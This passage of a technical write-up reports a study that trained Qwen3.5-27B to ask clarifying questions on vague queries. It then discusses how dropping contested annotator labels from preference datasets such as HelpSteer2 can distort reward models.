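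Zhang, Bao and colleagues trained a model with a simulated user that had the complete request but revealed a missing detail only if the model asked about it. They scored each question on the information it obtained immediately and on how well the conversation could go from there. A better final answer raised the score, and more turns lowered it. They worked out the possible conversations in advance so that they didn't have to run a simulated user throughout training.

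The table shows how often a model asked before answering, and how well its final answer covered the information in the complete request without adding unsupported assumptions (F1):

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asked, task unclear | Asked, task and details missing | Asked, complete query | F1, task unclear | F1, task and details missing | F1, complete query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
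| Prompted to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Trained to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

None of the seven untrained models, including GPT-5.4, asked for clarification on more than 11% of either kind of vague query. When Qwen was prompted to ask, it did so for complete queries nearly as often as for vague ones, while training taught it to distinguish between them.

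Asking questions probably explains only part of the improvement in the answers. After training, F1 rose by 0.16 even on complete queries, where the model rarely asked questions. It rose by about the same amount (0.15) when only the task was unclear, and by 0.29 when details were missing too. Asking therefore helps most clearly on queries that leave out a lot.

Two graduate students judged whether 100 of the vague queries called for a clarifying question. One said yes for 98% of those with an unclear task and the other for 96%, and both said yes for all of those that also lacked details. But they could see the complete query while deciding, so they knew what was missing. These figures therefore probably overstate how often annotators would favour a question if they saw only the vague query. For example, someone who saw only the request for five bullet points on an article's economic implications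 might reasonably assume that the user wanted a summary.

The simulated user also made asking clarifying questions look easier than it is, because it answered every relevant question. Zhang, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that real users may give partial answers, change the subject or lose patience. On AmbigQA, a separate set of questions that included many with several valid interpretations, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification on only 16.3% of the ambiguous ones, up from 1.1% for the original model.

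### Dropping contested pairs or keeping every label

The easiest change is to treat existing labels differently. NVIDIA left pairs with high disagreement out of the public release of HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 pairs. The version that Zhang and colleagues analysed in *Diverging Preferences* has about 12,000. If the roughly 2,000 excluded pairs had the same mix of causes of disagreement as the contested pairs in that analysis, about 440 of them (22%) involved underspecified tasks.

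Dropping pairs that annotators disagree on removes many careless labels, but it also removes underspecified prompts more often than clear ones. As a made-up example, suppose three annotators judge each pair and the developer keeps only unanimous ones. If each annotator makes a mistake 10% of the time on a clear prompt, 73% of clear prompts are kept (0.9³ + 0.1³). If annotators split 60 to 40 between two readings of an underspecified prompt, only 28% are kept (0.6³ + 0.4³).

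The surviving underspecified prompts also give a false impression of consensus:

`share favouring the commoner reading = 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 77%`

A reward model fitted to every label would put the response that fits the annotators' more common reading ahead by 0.41. A model fitted only to the unanimous pairs would put it ahead by 1.22, three times as much. With n annotators, a unanimity rule multiplies the lead by n. If the annotators' more common reading is the one prompt writers less often intend, the rule makes the reward model more confident in the wrong response.

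Real filters are usually less strict, but they can still remove evidence of a second reading. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues dropped a pair if even one annotator marked neither response as valid. If both responses to the PostgreSQL prompt played a talking character, that annotator might have been the only one to realise that the user wanted a command line.

Some researchers instead filter by preference strength. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. Their slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on pairs where one response was rated much better. This filter removes many inconsistent judgements but keeps strong, opposing preferences, which are more likely to come from different readings of the prompt.

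Keeping all the labels costs nothing extra, because the developer has already paid for them. It also seems to do little harm to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' reward models did slightly worse with all labels than with majority labels, but each dataset had only 500 test pairs, so differences that small could easily be due to chance. Neither this comparison nor Fang and colleagues' test of vote shares shows what happens when a developer drops contested pairs.

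Another result suggests that dropping them doesn't teach a reward model when to be unsure. Zhang and colleagues used MultiPref to test Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which had trained on part of HelpSteer2. The model gave its preferred response an average probability of 84% when annotators agreed, and still 76% when most of them called a tie. Its other training data could also explain this confidence.

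Keeping every label records that annotators disagreed, but not why. A developer could return the contested pairs to the annotators and ask what they thought the prompt's author wanted. If their answers revealed two readings, the developer could turn the pair into two training examples, each stating one reading and the response preferred under it. Pitis and colleagues' experiments suggest that reward models can learn from examples like these. This method would add work only for the contested pairs, but it would miss any prompt that all the annotators misread in the same way, because the shared misreading would give them no reason to disagree.
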